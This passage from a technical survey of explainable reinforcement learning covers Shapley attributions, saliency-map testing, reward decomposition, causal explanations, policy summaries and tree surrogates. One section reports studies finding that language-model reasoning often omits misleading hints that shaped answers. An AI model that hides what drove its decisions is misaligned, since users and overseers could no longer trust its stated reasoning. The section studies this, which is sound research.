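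The marginal version of Shapley values can create states that the environment never produces, just as it can create impossible loan applicants. In the road-sign example, it combines a right arrow with a distance of 2 miles, a sign the car never sees. In noughts and crosses, it can produce a board with five noughts and two crosses. The network will return an output for such a board, but it never had to play from one, so the output may be unrelated to how it plays. Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional version for this reason.

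The road-sign example shows a drawback of that choice. By the original description, the car simply follows the arrows, but the distance gets half the credit because either feature identifies the junction on this route. The unused monthly income got credit in the loan model in the same way. The marginal version would give the arrow 0.5 and the distance nothing. Beechey and colleagues answer that neural networks use nearly all their inputs to some degree, so an ignored feature is rare in practice. But a feature that the network hardly uses can still get half the credit. If two agents visit the same states equally often and act identically in them, the conditional version gives their actions the same explanation, even if one agent relies on the arrow and the other on the distance. A developer has to show both agents a sign with a wrong distance to find out which one it would mislead.

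### Testing saliency maps

Most saliency maps for agents rely on altered inputs that the game could never produce. A common method blurs a small circle of the screen, measures how much the network's outputs change, and repeats this across the image. Another finds the objects on the screen and paints over them with the background colour. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, point out that the network's response to such inputs may not be well defined, and they tested the conclusions researchers had been drawing from these maps.

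They first reviewed a pool of 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. These 11 papers made 46 separate claims. In all 46, the papers treated the highlighted areas as what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also proposed what it had learned. They gave further experimental evidence for only 3.

Atrey and colleagues then ran their own experiments on two Atari games, using a reimplementation that let them change the game's state, so every altered screen was one the game could produce. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and saliency maps highlight it, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the bricks are moved sideways. The highlight weakened when the bricks were moved left and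 strengthened when they were moved right, so it depended on the tunnel's position.

The other experiments used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The maps highlighted the displayed score nearly as strongly as the player's figure, suggesting that the agent used the score to find its way. The researchers altered the displayed score in four ways, such as freezing it or replacing it with random numbers. The agent's performance dropped by different amounts, often because it died early, while the highlight on the score stayed almost the same. The score affected the agent's play, but the map did not show how. The maps also seemed to highlight enemies more when they were close, but over 1,000 frames the correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies themselves, the correlation was close to zero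 for all five.

These three hypotheses concern agents of one design, and Atrey and colleagues chose them after watching the maps. They therefore conclude only that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses about an agent but can't establish them. Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, add that when a hypothesis fails, this kind of experiment can't show whether the map misrepresented the network or the viewer misread an accurate map.

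The researchers therefore tested the maps without human viewers, using five methods on agents for four Atari games. One test replaced the network's learned parameters with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. A map that reflects what the network learned should then change considerably, but the maps from one popular method, Noise Sensitivity, changed little when the output layer was randomised. This method adds up the changes in the Q-values of all actions. The problem largely disappeared when the researchers measured only the change in the Q-value of the action being explained.

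The other test began with a fully obscured screen and uncovered it 84 pixels at a time, starting with those the map ranked highest. With a good map, the network's output should recover quickly. The results depended heavily on how the researchers obscured the screen. For the state's value in Pac-Man, a method that covers patches in black scored 3.08 when the obscured parts were black, while a random map scored 0.53. When the obscured parts were random noise, the method scored 0.54, worse than the random map's 0.85. A method that covers patches in grey showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.32 with black and 2.98 with noise. A map can look faithful because the test removes information in the same way as the method that produced the map.

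Huber, Limmer and André also found that the best method depended on what was being explained. A Q-value combines how good the state is with how much better one action is than the others. The SARFA method was best at finding what mattered for the choice of action, while covering patches was among the best for the value of the state. SARFA did not mark the displayed score in any of the Pac-Man maps they looked at, though all the other methods often did. The score indicates how well the game is going, but by the rules a player doesn't need it to choose a move. The difference between these two targets is close to the difference between explaining an action and explaining a prediction, and it is unclear which of the two many published saliency maps show.

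In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) report that most studies still draw saliency maps for a few frames from one trained agent and interpret them by eye. They instead add up the saliency within each object, such as the ball or the paddle, and average it over a fixed set of 50 screens. Because the screens stay the same throughout training, any change in the averages must come from the network. They compare agents trained under different conditions, repeat key results with other saliency methods, and check the averages against behaviour, for example by recolouring the bricks in Breakout and measuring how well the agents play. Differences in saliency corresponded to measurable differences in behaviour, and the method revealed agents that had overfitted to redundant sensory inputs. The researchers include the behavioural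 tests because they hold that the averages alone cannot show that a policy uses a feature.

### Approximating the Shapley values

Shapley values based on the agent's own states avoid impossible inputs, but calculating them exactly requires averaging over all states for every subset of the features. A 4-by-4 game of Minesweeper has 16 features and about 175,000 states, so a single explanation involves over 11 billion combinations of subset and state. Beechey and colleagues describe this as near the limit of what is feasible. The exact calculation would be infeasible for a Pac-Man agent whose input has 28,224 pixel values.

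Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the calculation with neural networks. The first network takes a state with some features masked and learns to predict the probability that the full policy takes a given action. Many states are identical once masked, so the best prediction is the average over them, which is $\tilde\pi_s^a(C)$. A second network learns to output the contributions of all features at once. Explaining the return would normally require solving a separate reinforcement learning problem for every combination of a state and a set of known features. Beechey and Şimşek instead train a single value network that takes the state being explained and the set of known features as additional inputs.

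The approximations of the return explanation had a mean squared error below 0.01 on a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, which is small enough to compute exact values. Errors in the first network carried over to the later ones. The researchers then trained the networks for action explanations on larger versions, with up to 36 features and at least 280 billion states. Training at that size took about as many updates as on a version with 24 features and 43 million states. The method can therefore run at that scale, but its accuracy there is unknown because nobody can compute the exact values. The second network might have learned to explain the first one's mistakes.

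A variant drops the first network. In place of each average, it uses the action probability from one randomly chosen state that matches the known features, and the noise cancels out during training. On the small Mastermind game, this halved the total training time and was as accurate as using exact averages. However, it requires matching states, and when features are continuous, a recording of the agent's experience may contain few or none. Beechey and Şimşek name this as an open problem. They have not yet tested whether the explanations help people.

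Qian and colleagues apply the same policy-based definition to Atari agents. Computing a contribution for every pixel would be impractical, so they first use a network to compress each screen into 16 features. The contributions therefore belong to these learned features, which may not correspond to game objects such as ghosts or pellets. To make the results readable, they train simple surrogate models on the compressed features and have a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, describe them in words.

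## Explaining an action by what came before and what follows

Even an accurate feature attribution covers only the state in which the agent acts. A passenger who asks why a self-driving car changed lanes may want to hear about the van that cut in a few seconds earlier, or about the time the manoeuvre will save. A loan refusal needs no explanation in terms of earlier or later events, because the classifier decides in a single step.

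### Comparing what would follow

People who ask why an agent took one action often have an alternative in mind. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) answers them by simulating both courses of action and reporting the differences. In the paper's example, an agent crosses a grid from the bottom left to the top right, past a forest, some traps and a monster. A user asks why it goes up and then right, instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up.

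The method first turns the user's alternative into a complete policy with its own Q-values:

$$Q_f(s,a)=Q_t(s,a)+Q_I(s,a)$$

Here $Q_t$ is the agent's learned Q-value, and $Q_I$ is a bonus for the actions the user named, large enough that the alternative policy chooses them. The bonus shrinks with distance from the current state, so the alternative policy gradually returns to the agent's normal behaviour. The user therefore only has to describe the part of the route in question. A transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, simulates several steps of both policies. Classifiers then translate the simulated states into terms such as "in the forest" or "next to the monster", and the explanation lists only the terms that differ. For example, it might list that the agent's route crosses the forest and reaches the goal, while the alternative ends beside the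 monster.

Someone has to choose the terms, and if nobody knows the exact rules of the environment, the developers must also train the transition model. A more basic problem is that the simulated outcome may differ from what the agent's Q-values predict. For example, if an agent overrates a shortcut that ends in a trap, the simulation correctly shows the trap, but that doesn't explain why the agent took the shortcut. The method of van der Waa and colleagues can also look up the agent's own values for the simulated states, which would help a developer notice the mismatch.

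### Splitting the Q-value

The Q-value is the agent's own prediction, but it is a single number. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, divide the reward into meaningful types, such as the fuel cost and crash penalty of a lunar lander, and train a separate Q-value for each type $c$. The parts add up to the whole, so the difference between two actions also splits into parts:

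$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{c}Q_c(s,a),\qquad \Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2)=Q_c(s,a_1)-Q_c(s,a_2)$$

Suppose a car is behind a slow lorry and can either overtake or follow. The penalty for a collision is 1,000 points, and the probability of one is 0.9% if the car overtakes and 0.2% if it follows.

| Reward type | Overtake | Follow | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | −10 | −22 | +12 |
| Collision | −9 | −2 | −7 |
| Fuel | −6 | −5 | −1 |
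| Comfort | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| Total | −26 | −33 | +7 |

The car overtakes. That is the worse choice for safety, but the time saved is worth more points than the added risk costs.

A table like this becomes hard to read with many reward types, and the game Dota 2 has more than ten. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation. It starts with the smallest set of advantages that outweighs the total of all the disadvantages. The disadvantages of overtaking total 8, and the time advantage alone is 12, so comfort is left out. The explanation then adds the fewest disadvantages that make all the chosen advantages necessary. Here the collision risk is enough, so fuel is left out too. The resulting explanation is that overtaking saves time despite a higher risk of collision.

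The parts are still averages, so a collision value of −9 could mean either a small chance of a much larger loss or a certain loss of 9 points, perhaps from a scraped mirror. A passenger would probably want to know which it was.

The parts must also describe the policy the agent actually follows. An earlier algorithm trained each part as if the agent would pursue only that type of reward. In a small grid world with gold and treasure, its agent stopped directly below a treasure chest and pushed against a wall until the episode ended. Opening the chest would have ended the episode, and the split values showed that the part for gold still included gold to be collected later, although the agent never went to get it. The algorithm of Juozapaitis and colleagues first finds the action with the highest total and then updates every part for that action. They proved that the parts converge to the correct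 values for the optimal policy, provided that the agent stores its values in a table rather than a neural network.

*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example from the Atari game Gopher, in which the agent chose to move left without firing because of the reward type connected with the gopher. For that type, the value of moving left was 0.396 higher than that of moving left while firing, which outweighed a value 0.047 lower for the type connected with the ground.

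*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) also splits a Q-value, but by time, into the rewards expected at each future step. For the left turn in Pac-Man, this split would show that most of the predicted reward came from the fifth step, and a split by reward type would show that it came from a ghost. *TalkToAgent* (2025) offers both kinds of split and uses a language model to rewrite the reward function's code into separate parts. This saves the developer work, but the quality of the explanation then depends on how well the language model chooses the parts.

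### From an action to a later goal

Split Q-values show which reward an action leads to, but not how it leads there. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) traces the steps in between with a causal graph. Its main example is a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, in which a player builds a base and an army to destroy the opponent's. The graph's nodes are quantities such as the number of supply depots or of the player's own units. Each arrow represents a particular action's influence on one of these quantities, and the arrows end at the quantities that bring reward, the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed. The researchers specify the arrows by hand. Regression models fitted to the agent's experience during training then estimate the strength of each influence.

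To explain why the agent built a supply depot, the method follows the arrows from that action to the rewards. If the chain is long, it keeps only the immediate effect and the goal. To explain why the agent did not build barracks instead, it estimates the conditions under which barracks would have been the better choice and compares them with the actual ones. The agent had one supply depot, and barracks would have been better if it had three, so the explanation is that the agent needs more supply depots to reach its goal of destroying enemy units and buildings.

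The arrows describe the game well, but they don't describe the agent's policy. An agent that built supply depots at random could get much the same explanation, because depots would still help to win battles. Madumal and colleagues partly address this by testing whether their model can predict the agent's next action. They argue that a model that can't do this is of no use to a person.

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) draws on 240 explanations that 30 people wrote about StarCraft agents. These explanations referred mostly to a future action that depended on the current one, following the pattern "A enables B and B causes C". For example, water from a storm enables someone to slip on ice the next day, and the slip causes an accident. The method trains a recurrent neural network, a type suited to sequences, to predict the later action that the current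 one makes possible. It also represents the agent's policy with a decision tree, which ties the explanation more closely to what this agent does. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) presents a method that replaces the agent's action with another, simulates the next steps with a learned model of the environment, and compares the resulting causal chains.

### Changing a goal or an earlier event

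A counterfactual explanation of a loan refusal describes a change to the application that would have led to approval. The first counterfactual methods for agents similarly generate an altered game screen on which the network would choose another action. Gajcin and Dusparic object that such a screen can look almost identical to the original and yet take many steps of play to reach. They also want counterfactuals to cover changes beyond features, such as a change to the agent's goal, its preference among objectives, an outside event or a social expectation. The result could be a different action, plan or policy.

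In one example, a self-driving taxi carrying a passenger takes a longer route because it is on its way to pick up a second passenger. No feature of the road explains the detour. If the taxi's goal had been to deliver the first passenger, it would have taken the shorter route.

Checking a statement like this requires changing the goal. Some agents receive their goal as an input, so a developer can rerun them with a different one. An ordinary network has no such input, but split Q-values allow an estimate for a single decision. In the overtaking example, if the collision part counts $w$ times as much, the advantage of overtaking is $14-7w$. The car would therefore follow the lorry if collisions counted more than twice as much as they do now. This estimate holds only if the car drives as before after that decision. A car retrained with a higher penalty would also drive differently later, which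 would change all the Q-values.

Explaining an action by earlier events requires a different procedure. In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024) rewind a driving simulation to a moment before the action, then run it forward many times, varying how the other vehicles behave. In one scenario, a car changes lanes after another vehicle cuts in front of it and slows down. The method compares the runs in which the car changes lanes with those in which it doesn't. Changing lanes shortens the journey, so the method gives that as the purpose. The method also fits a simple classifier that predicts from the other vehicles' behaviour whether the car will change lanes. The slow vehicle ahead is a strong predictor, so the method gives it as the cause.

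The method requires only a simulator that covers the other drivers as well as the car, not a hand-drawn causal graph. Gyevnar and colleagues found that it still identified the right causes when they varied the number of simulations and the accuracy of the simulator. Driving suits the method because such simulators are widely available.

### The smallest explanation of a whole run

All these methods start from one action or a short plan. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, explain every action in a run together. They extend the idea of a sufficient set of features from one input to $k$ consecutive steps. An explanation consists of sets $E_1,\dots,E_k$, one for each step, such that fixing those features at their actual values forces the network $N$ to choose the same actions $a_1,\dots,a_k$:

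$$\text{if } x_i \text{ agrees with } s_i \text{ on } E_i \text{ at every step } i,\quad\text{then } N(x_i)=a_i \text{ at every step } i$$

Here $s_i$ is the actual state at step $i$. The condition must hold for every permitted run, meaning every sequence of states $x_1,\dots,x_k$ in which the environment's rules allow each state to follow from the previous one and the network's action there.

A small example has three features, each 0 or 1, and a rule that the third never changes during a run. The run has two steps, with states (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), and the network chooses the same action in both. In either state, the value of the third feature alone is enough to guarantee that action, so explaining each step separately gives two entries, the third feature at step one and again at step two. The second entry is redundant because the third feature keeps its value from step one, so the smallest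 explanation of the run has one entry.

The direct method of checking a candidate unrolls the network into $k$ copies, one for each step, and links the input of each copy to the state and action before it. A verification program then searches for a permitted run that agrees with the real one on the fixed features but contains a different action. If none exists, the candidate is sufficient. The computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the unrolled network.

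Bassan and colleagues found a faster way. They start with every feature fixed at every step, then check one by one whether each feature of the first step can be released, keeping it fixed only if releasing it could change the first action. They then do the same for each later step in order. Because the features of all the steps after the one being checked are still fixed, each check needs only one copy of the network. No feature can be dropped from the resulting set, although a smaller set may exist. To find the smallest set, they start from combinations of features that could alter an action if changed. Every sufficient set must include at least one feature from each combination.

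The experiments used agents that find their way across a grid using eight input features, in runs of up to 14 steps. Combining separate explanations of each step gave 34 entries on average, compared with 18 for the step-by-step release. In a search for the smallest sets, the averages were 35 and 7, respectively. The search for the smallest set took 39 seconds on average and succeeded for 99.7% of the runs, while using the fully unrolled network succeeded for only 30% within the time limit.

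The guarantee is stronger than anything a saliency map offers, but it covers only what determined the actions, not their purpose. The method also needs the environment's rules in logical form and a network small enough to verify. Eight inputs are far fewer than the pixels of an Atari screen.

### Reasons that are patterns over time

A list of features at particular steps is sometimes the wrong kind of explanation. *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (Frenkel and Rutman Moshe, 2026) gives the example of a program that shares a resource between two users. The program grants every request from user 1, but once user 1 has made a request, it never grants user 2 access again. If both users make requests at every step, user 1's request at step 0 is a sufficient reason why user 2 never gets access.

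Now suppose we ask why user 1 gets access infinitely often. Any infinite set of user 1's requests is sufficient, and it stays sufficient if we remove a request, so no sufficient set of events is minimal. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe therefore allow the reason to be a pattern over time, here "user 1 makes requests infinitely often". They prove that every such question has exactly one minimal temporal reason, the weakest condition on the inputs that guarantees the outcome.

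This reason is the same for every run with that outcome, so an explanation that starts from one run becomes a global explanation of when the system produces the outcome. The theory covers systems with finitely many states and known transitions, and Frenkel and Rutman Moshe have not applied it to neural policies.

### Trajectories of agents with several objectives

Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, ask which stretches of an agent's behaviour serve which objective. Their agents receive a preference as an input, for example equal weight on speed and on saving energy. For each preference, they record 25 runs of the trained agent, cut them into overlapping segments of 20 steps and group similar segments into clusters. They then train one new policy on all the segments and further policies that each leave out one cluster. If leaving out a cluster makes the policy faster but increases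 its energy use, the behaviour in that cluster probably saved energy but slowed the agent.

One test agent controls HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot. With equal weights, leaving out one cluster raised the speed return by 34% and lowered the energy-saving return by 15%. In recordings, the segments in this cluster were small, slow hops. Leaving out another cluster lowered the speed return by 29% and raised the energy-saving return by 11%.

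The other results were less clear. With three quarters of the weight on speed, no omission changed either return by more than 5%. For a four-legged robot rewarded for distance in two directions, leaving out one cluster lowered both returns by 13 to 14%. The researchers attribute this to the loss of fast diagonal movement, but acknowledge that poorer training data can also lower both returns. All the comparisons are also between newly trained imitations. With equal weights, the imitation trained on all the HalfCheetah segments was about 10% worse on speed than the original agent, so it may differ in other parts of its behavior too.

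### The written reasoning of language-model agents

Language-model agents usually write out their reasoning before they act, and developers now train many of them to do so by reinforcement learning. This reasoning can mention past events, goals and expected results, but it is a true local explanation only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its decision. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) makes this condition precise by requiring that the prompt influence the answer through the written reasoning. The condition fails if a misleading hint in the prompt changes the answer while the reasoning stays almost the same and never mentions the hint.

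Researchers commonly measure faithfulness by planting such hints. According to *Mind the GAP* (2026), Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models' reasoning mentioned the hints they used in fewer than 20% of cases. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a much higher figure for 12 open-weight reasoning models. In 10,506 cases where a misleading hint had influenced the answer, the models acknowledged the hint only in their thinking text, which they write before the visible answer, 55.4% of the time, and nowhere 11.8% of the time. The thinking text therefore mentioned the hint in about 88% of cases and the visible answer in only about 33%, so a user who sees only the answer would usually not learn that the hint had influenced it.

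The two studies used different models and tests, so the gap between 20% and 88% does not show that models have improved. Even within *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, the share of cases where only the thinking text acknowledged the hint differed substantially between models and between types of hint.

Planted hints cover only causes that the researchers chose. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints, including answers that models reached by clearly illogical steps without admitting it. In a separate session, the researchers asked the models to check their own reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, marked a step as illogical in all 13 answers where people had confirmed such a step. It also did so in 40 of the 56 other answers, so the 13 out of 13 is weaker evidence than it seems that the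 model could recognise errors it had left unmentioned.

These tests concern answers to questions. For actions, Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, used a poker simulator that supplies a reference action for every decision, and asked separately whether the agent's conclusion followed from its reasoning and whether its action followed from its conclusion. The second link was reliable. The action contradicted the stated conclusion in 0.7% of decisions for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. (When Wang extracted the conclusions from free text instead of an explicit tag, the apparent rate was 22 to 26%, mostly because of extraction errors.)

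The first link was weaker. In about a third of Haiku's interpretable errors, and 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's, the agent estimated the situation correctly and restated its own rule, but then drew a conclusion that contradicted the rule. When Haiku misapplied its rule, it chose the more cautious option 99.5% of the time. Something outside the stated rule therefore pushed it towards caution, and a reader who took the rule as the explanation would predict the wrong action in those cases.

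*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tested more directly whether the text influences the action. The researchers took the beginning of an agent's reasoning from one decision in a grid world, inserted it into another decision, and made the agent act immediately. The action followed the inserted text, which shows that the reasoning influenced it. But changes in particular beliefs that an agent reported as it reasoned did not consistently explain changes in which action it favoured.

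## Explaining a whole policy

Developers get global explanations of classifiers by averaging explanations of individual predictions. If they do the same with explanations of an agent's actions in thousands of states, the most obvious average gives every feature a score of exactly zero.

### Contributions that cancel

Beechey and colleagues prove this for the Shapley values that explain an agent's behaviour. For every policy, action and feature, the feature's contribution to the action's probability averages to zero across states when each state is weighted by how often the agent is in it. In the road-sign example, the arrow contributes 0.25 to the probability of turning right at the first junction and −0.25 at the second, where the car turns left. The car is at each junction half the time, so the average is zero. The distance has the same two values, so its average is zero too.

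The cancellation follows from how the method treats unknown features. If the agent knows only the features in $C$, its action probability is an average over all matching states. Averaging that quantity again over the steady-state distribution gives the overall frequency of the action, whichever features are in $C$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p^{\pi}}\bigl[\tilde\pi_s^a(C)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p^{\pi}}\bigl[\pi(s,a)\bigr]$$

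Revealing one more feature therefore raises the probability in some states and lowers it in others by amounts that balance. The same argument applies to predictions of the return, where the arrow contributes −0.25 at the first junction and 0.25 at the second.

Signed values also average to zero for classifiers when an unknown feature is defined in the same conditional way. Averaging absolute values instead solves the problem for both classifiers and policies, and gives the arrow and the distance a score of 0.25 each.

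Unlike a classifier, an agent's policy produces the distribution of states over which its explanations are averaged. On a route with right turns at nine of its ten junctions, and a different distance on each junction's sign, the mean absolute contribution of each feature falls to 0.09 (the contribution is 0.05 at each right turn and −0.45 at the left turn), although the car follows its signs exactly as before. If two agents have different averages, they may respond differently to the same situation, or they may only get into different situations. Testing both on one fixed set of states separates these two explanations, though someone has to choose the states.

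Contributions to the return need not cancel, because they are measured from the return the agent would get by acting without information in one particular state, rather than from an average over states. The arrow contributes nothing to the return at the first junction and 2.5 points at the second, so its average is 1.25. Beechey and colleagues leave open whether this average is useful. Like a ranking of loan features, it undervalues features that matter only in rare cases. An agent's skill can make this problem worse, because the better the agent avoids emergencies, the less the average counts the feature that gets it out of them.

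Beechey and colleagues also suggest averaging the contributions to whichever action the agent takes. For the car, this gives 0.25 per feature, since the arrow supports the right turn at one junction and the left turn at the other. They consider the meaning of this average unclear. But for an agent that always takes the same action in the same state, the features' averages add up to one minus the sum of the squared action frequencies, which here is 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5. This total measures how varied the agent's actions are, and each feature's average Shapley value is its share of that variety.

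Some researchers plot each feature's score at every step of an episode instead of averaging the scores. Saulières lists six works that apply Shapley values to whole policies, usually in this way. The plot shows when each score changes, but viewers have to find the pattern themselves.

### Choosing which moments to show

Strategy summaries use a few recorded clips instead of the average. Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced the best-known method, HIGHLIGHTS, in 2018. It is based on the idea that the most informative moments are those when a wrong action would have serious consequences. Huber and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. Viewers learn little from a video of the car on an empty motorway about what it will do when another driver cuts in.

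HIGHLIGHTS measures the importance of a state by the gap between the agent's best and worst options:

$$I(s)=\max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)-\min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The algorithm runs the agent in simulation and computes this score at every step. It keeps a list of the most important states so far, up to a fixed number. When the list is full, a new state replaces the lowest-scoring one only if its own score is higher. For each state on the list, the algorithm saves a clip that includes the steps just before and after it, because a single frame seldom shows what the agent is doing. It then skips the next several steps so that clips don't overlap. The original experiments used 50 simulations and produced five clips of 40 steps each, with at least 50 steps between clips.

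The most important states are often similar. In Pac-Man, all five clips might show a narrow escape from a ghost. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state with the most similar state in the summary, and replaces that state if the new one is more important. Suppose the summary holds four escapes, with scores of 90, 85, 80 and 75, and one approach to a power pill, with a score of 30. If a fifth escape scores 60, the basic algorithm would replace the power pill clip with it. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would leave the summary unchanged, because it compares the new escape with the most similar of the other four, all of which have higher scores.

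Huber and colleagues changed both parts of the method for their Atari agents. They built the summary from a finished recording rather than during play, going through its states in order of importance and skipping any that were too similar to one already shown. They measured similarity by the distance between raw pixels. To set the threshold, they compared pairs among 1,000 randomly chosen states and counted the closest 3% as too similar. This removed obvious duplicates. But a ghost covers few pixels, so two screens that differ only in the ghost's position may count as similar even though they require opposite moves.

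They also replaced the importance score with the gap between the highest and second-highest Q-values. HIGHLIGHTS had worked in a simpler version of Pac-Man with four actions, whereas the Atari version has nine, and some of them overlap. "Left" and "up-left" often have the same effect, so an agent may hardly ever try one of them. Two of the three trained agents were clearly biased against certain actions. The Q-value of an action the agent has rarely tried can be arbitrarily low, and the lowest Q-value then reflects a lack of experience more than a danger. A small example shows how much the choice of score matters:

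| | Q-values of the four actions | Highest minus lowest | Highest minus second highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 10, 9.8, 9.7, −5 | 15 | 0.2 |
| State B | 10, 4, 3.5, 3 | 7 | 6 |

The original score ranks state A first, although three of its four actions are almost equally good and the agent may never have learned about the fourth. The new score ranks state B first, and only one action is good in that state.

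The new score also handles overlapping actions poorly. Suppose Pac-Man is cornered, "left" and "up-left" both lead to safety with Q-values of 10 and 9.9, and every other action loses 50 points. The new score is 0.1, so the summary would leave out a state in which most moves are disastrous. Treating equivalent actions as one action would solve this, but it requires knowing which actions are equivalent in each state.

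Both scores also depend on the agent's own estimates. If an agent wrongly values all its actions equally when it is next to a ghost, HIGHLIGHTS treats that state as unimportant, and the viewer may never see the agent's most serious weakness. The viewer also can't tell from the clips how often the moments they show occur. Randomly chosen clips reflect how often the agent visits each state in the long run, but they mostly show routine play.

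Other summaries use different criteria. Saulières counts 29 works on summarising policies, of which 13 select sequences of play and 8 select single critical states. Some of the sequence methods choose the examples from which a simulated learner could best reconstruct the policy. Another method arranges the milestones an agent must reach into a partial order, so a viewer can see which must come first. Only two of the 29 works compare two policies directly, although a developer would often want such a comparison after retraining an agent.

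### Trees that imitate the agent

A surrogate model gives the reader an explicit rule, such as "if the ball is left of the paddle, move left", whereas a summary shows examples from which the viewer must guess the rule. Saulières found 34 works that build surrogates of policies. Half use decision trees, nine use graphs and five use programs.

To train the surrogate, the developer records the agent's states and actions and fits a tree that predicts the action from the state, as in ordinary supervised learning. Suppose the tree matches the agent on 95% of the recorded steps. For a loan classifier, this would mean about one error in twenty applicants, but when the tree acts in place of the agent, its errors accumulate over the run. If these errors are independent, the tree completes 50 steps without a mismatch with probability $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. Some mismatches are harmless, but one wrong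 turn can take the tree into a part of the maze that the agent never visits. The tree was not fitted on states from there, so its error rate may be far above 5%.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Let $J$ be the expected total cost of a run of $T$ steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 per step, and let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the imitator $\hat\pi$ errs in a state drawn from the original agent's runs. Then

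$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi)+T^2\varepsilon$$

Roughly, each of the $T$ steps carries a risk $\varepsilon$ of a first mistake, and after a mistake each of the remaining steps may cost 1. On some tasks, the extra cost does grow with the square of the run's length. For the tree above, the bound is 2,500 × 0.05 = 125. A run of 50 steps can't cost more than 50, so 95% agreement guarantees nothing. To guarantee an extra cost of at most 1, the tree would have to match the agent on 99.96% of steps.

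DAgger, the method that Ross and colleagues propose, trains the imitator on the states that the imitator itself reaches. It first fits an imitator to the agent's recorded runs. It then runs the imitator, records the action the original agent would take in each state the imitator reaches, adds these examples to the data and fits a new imitator to all the data. After several rounds, it keeps the imitator that performs best in validation. Labeling the extra states would be a lot of work for a human expert, but a developer can query a trained agent as often as necessary.

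DAgger replaces the bound with $J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi)+uT\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant. $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any single imitator of the chosen type can achieve on the states collected over $N$ rounds, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the original agent takes over afterwards. When the agent can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the added term grows only in proportion to $T$. When one mistake ruins the rest of the run, as when a robot falls over, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic again. More rounds don't help a tree that is too small to represent the policy, because $\varepsilon_N$ stays high.

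Later theory has narrowed down when this helps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no algorithm avoids quadratic growth in error, even if it can query the expert, so in the worst case DAgger is no better than plain imitation. Many experiments have still found DAgger better, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) suggests that the benefit may come from something other than the length of the task. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), the growth is at most quadratic when states and actions are discrete, and a different loss function can remove the harmful dependence on length. In continuous control, such as moving a robot's joints, errors can grow exponentially, and changing the learning procedure alone cannot prevent this. The paper's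 remedies are to have the imitator commit to several actions at a time and to collect data beyond the expert's usual path. Such compounding errors could explain some of the gap between TREX's imitations and the original agents.

### What a tree leaves out

VIPER, the surrogate method that later work most often uses for comparison, adds one idea to DAgger. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, observed that DAgger treats all mismatches alike, although some cost far more than others. VIPER therefore resamples the data before it fits each tree, choosing states in proportion to

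$$\tilde\ell(s)=V^{\pi}(s)-\min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the return the agent expects from state $s$. If the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, this weight is the same as the original HIGHLIGHTS score. The tree then concentrates on the states in which a mistake would be expensive. It also has the same weakness, since an action that the agent never learned about can make a harmless state look critical.

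A constructed example shows why the share of matching steps is a poor guide to performance. The only surrogates available are "always go left" and "always go right". "Always go left" earns no reward, even though the share of steps on which it disagrees with the agent shrinks towards zero as the task gets longer. "Always go right" disagrees on a substantial share of steps but earns almost the maximum reward.

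"Always right" is the better choice for someone who wants a policy that works, but not for someone who wants to know how the agent behaves, because it earns its reward by a different route from the agent's. VIPER's weighting favours performance. Suppose a Pac-Man agent always circles an empty part of the maze clockwise, and all its Q-values there are nearly equal. VIPER gives these states almost no weight, so the tree may go anticlockwise without losing reward, and a developer who reads the tree would not learn that the agent always goes clockwise.

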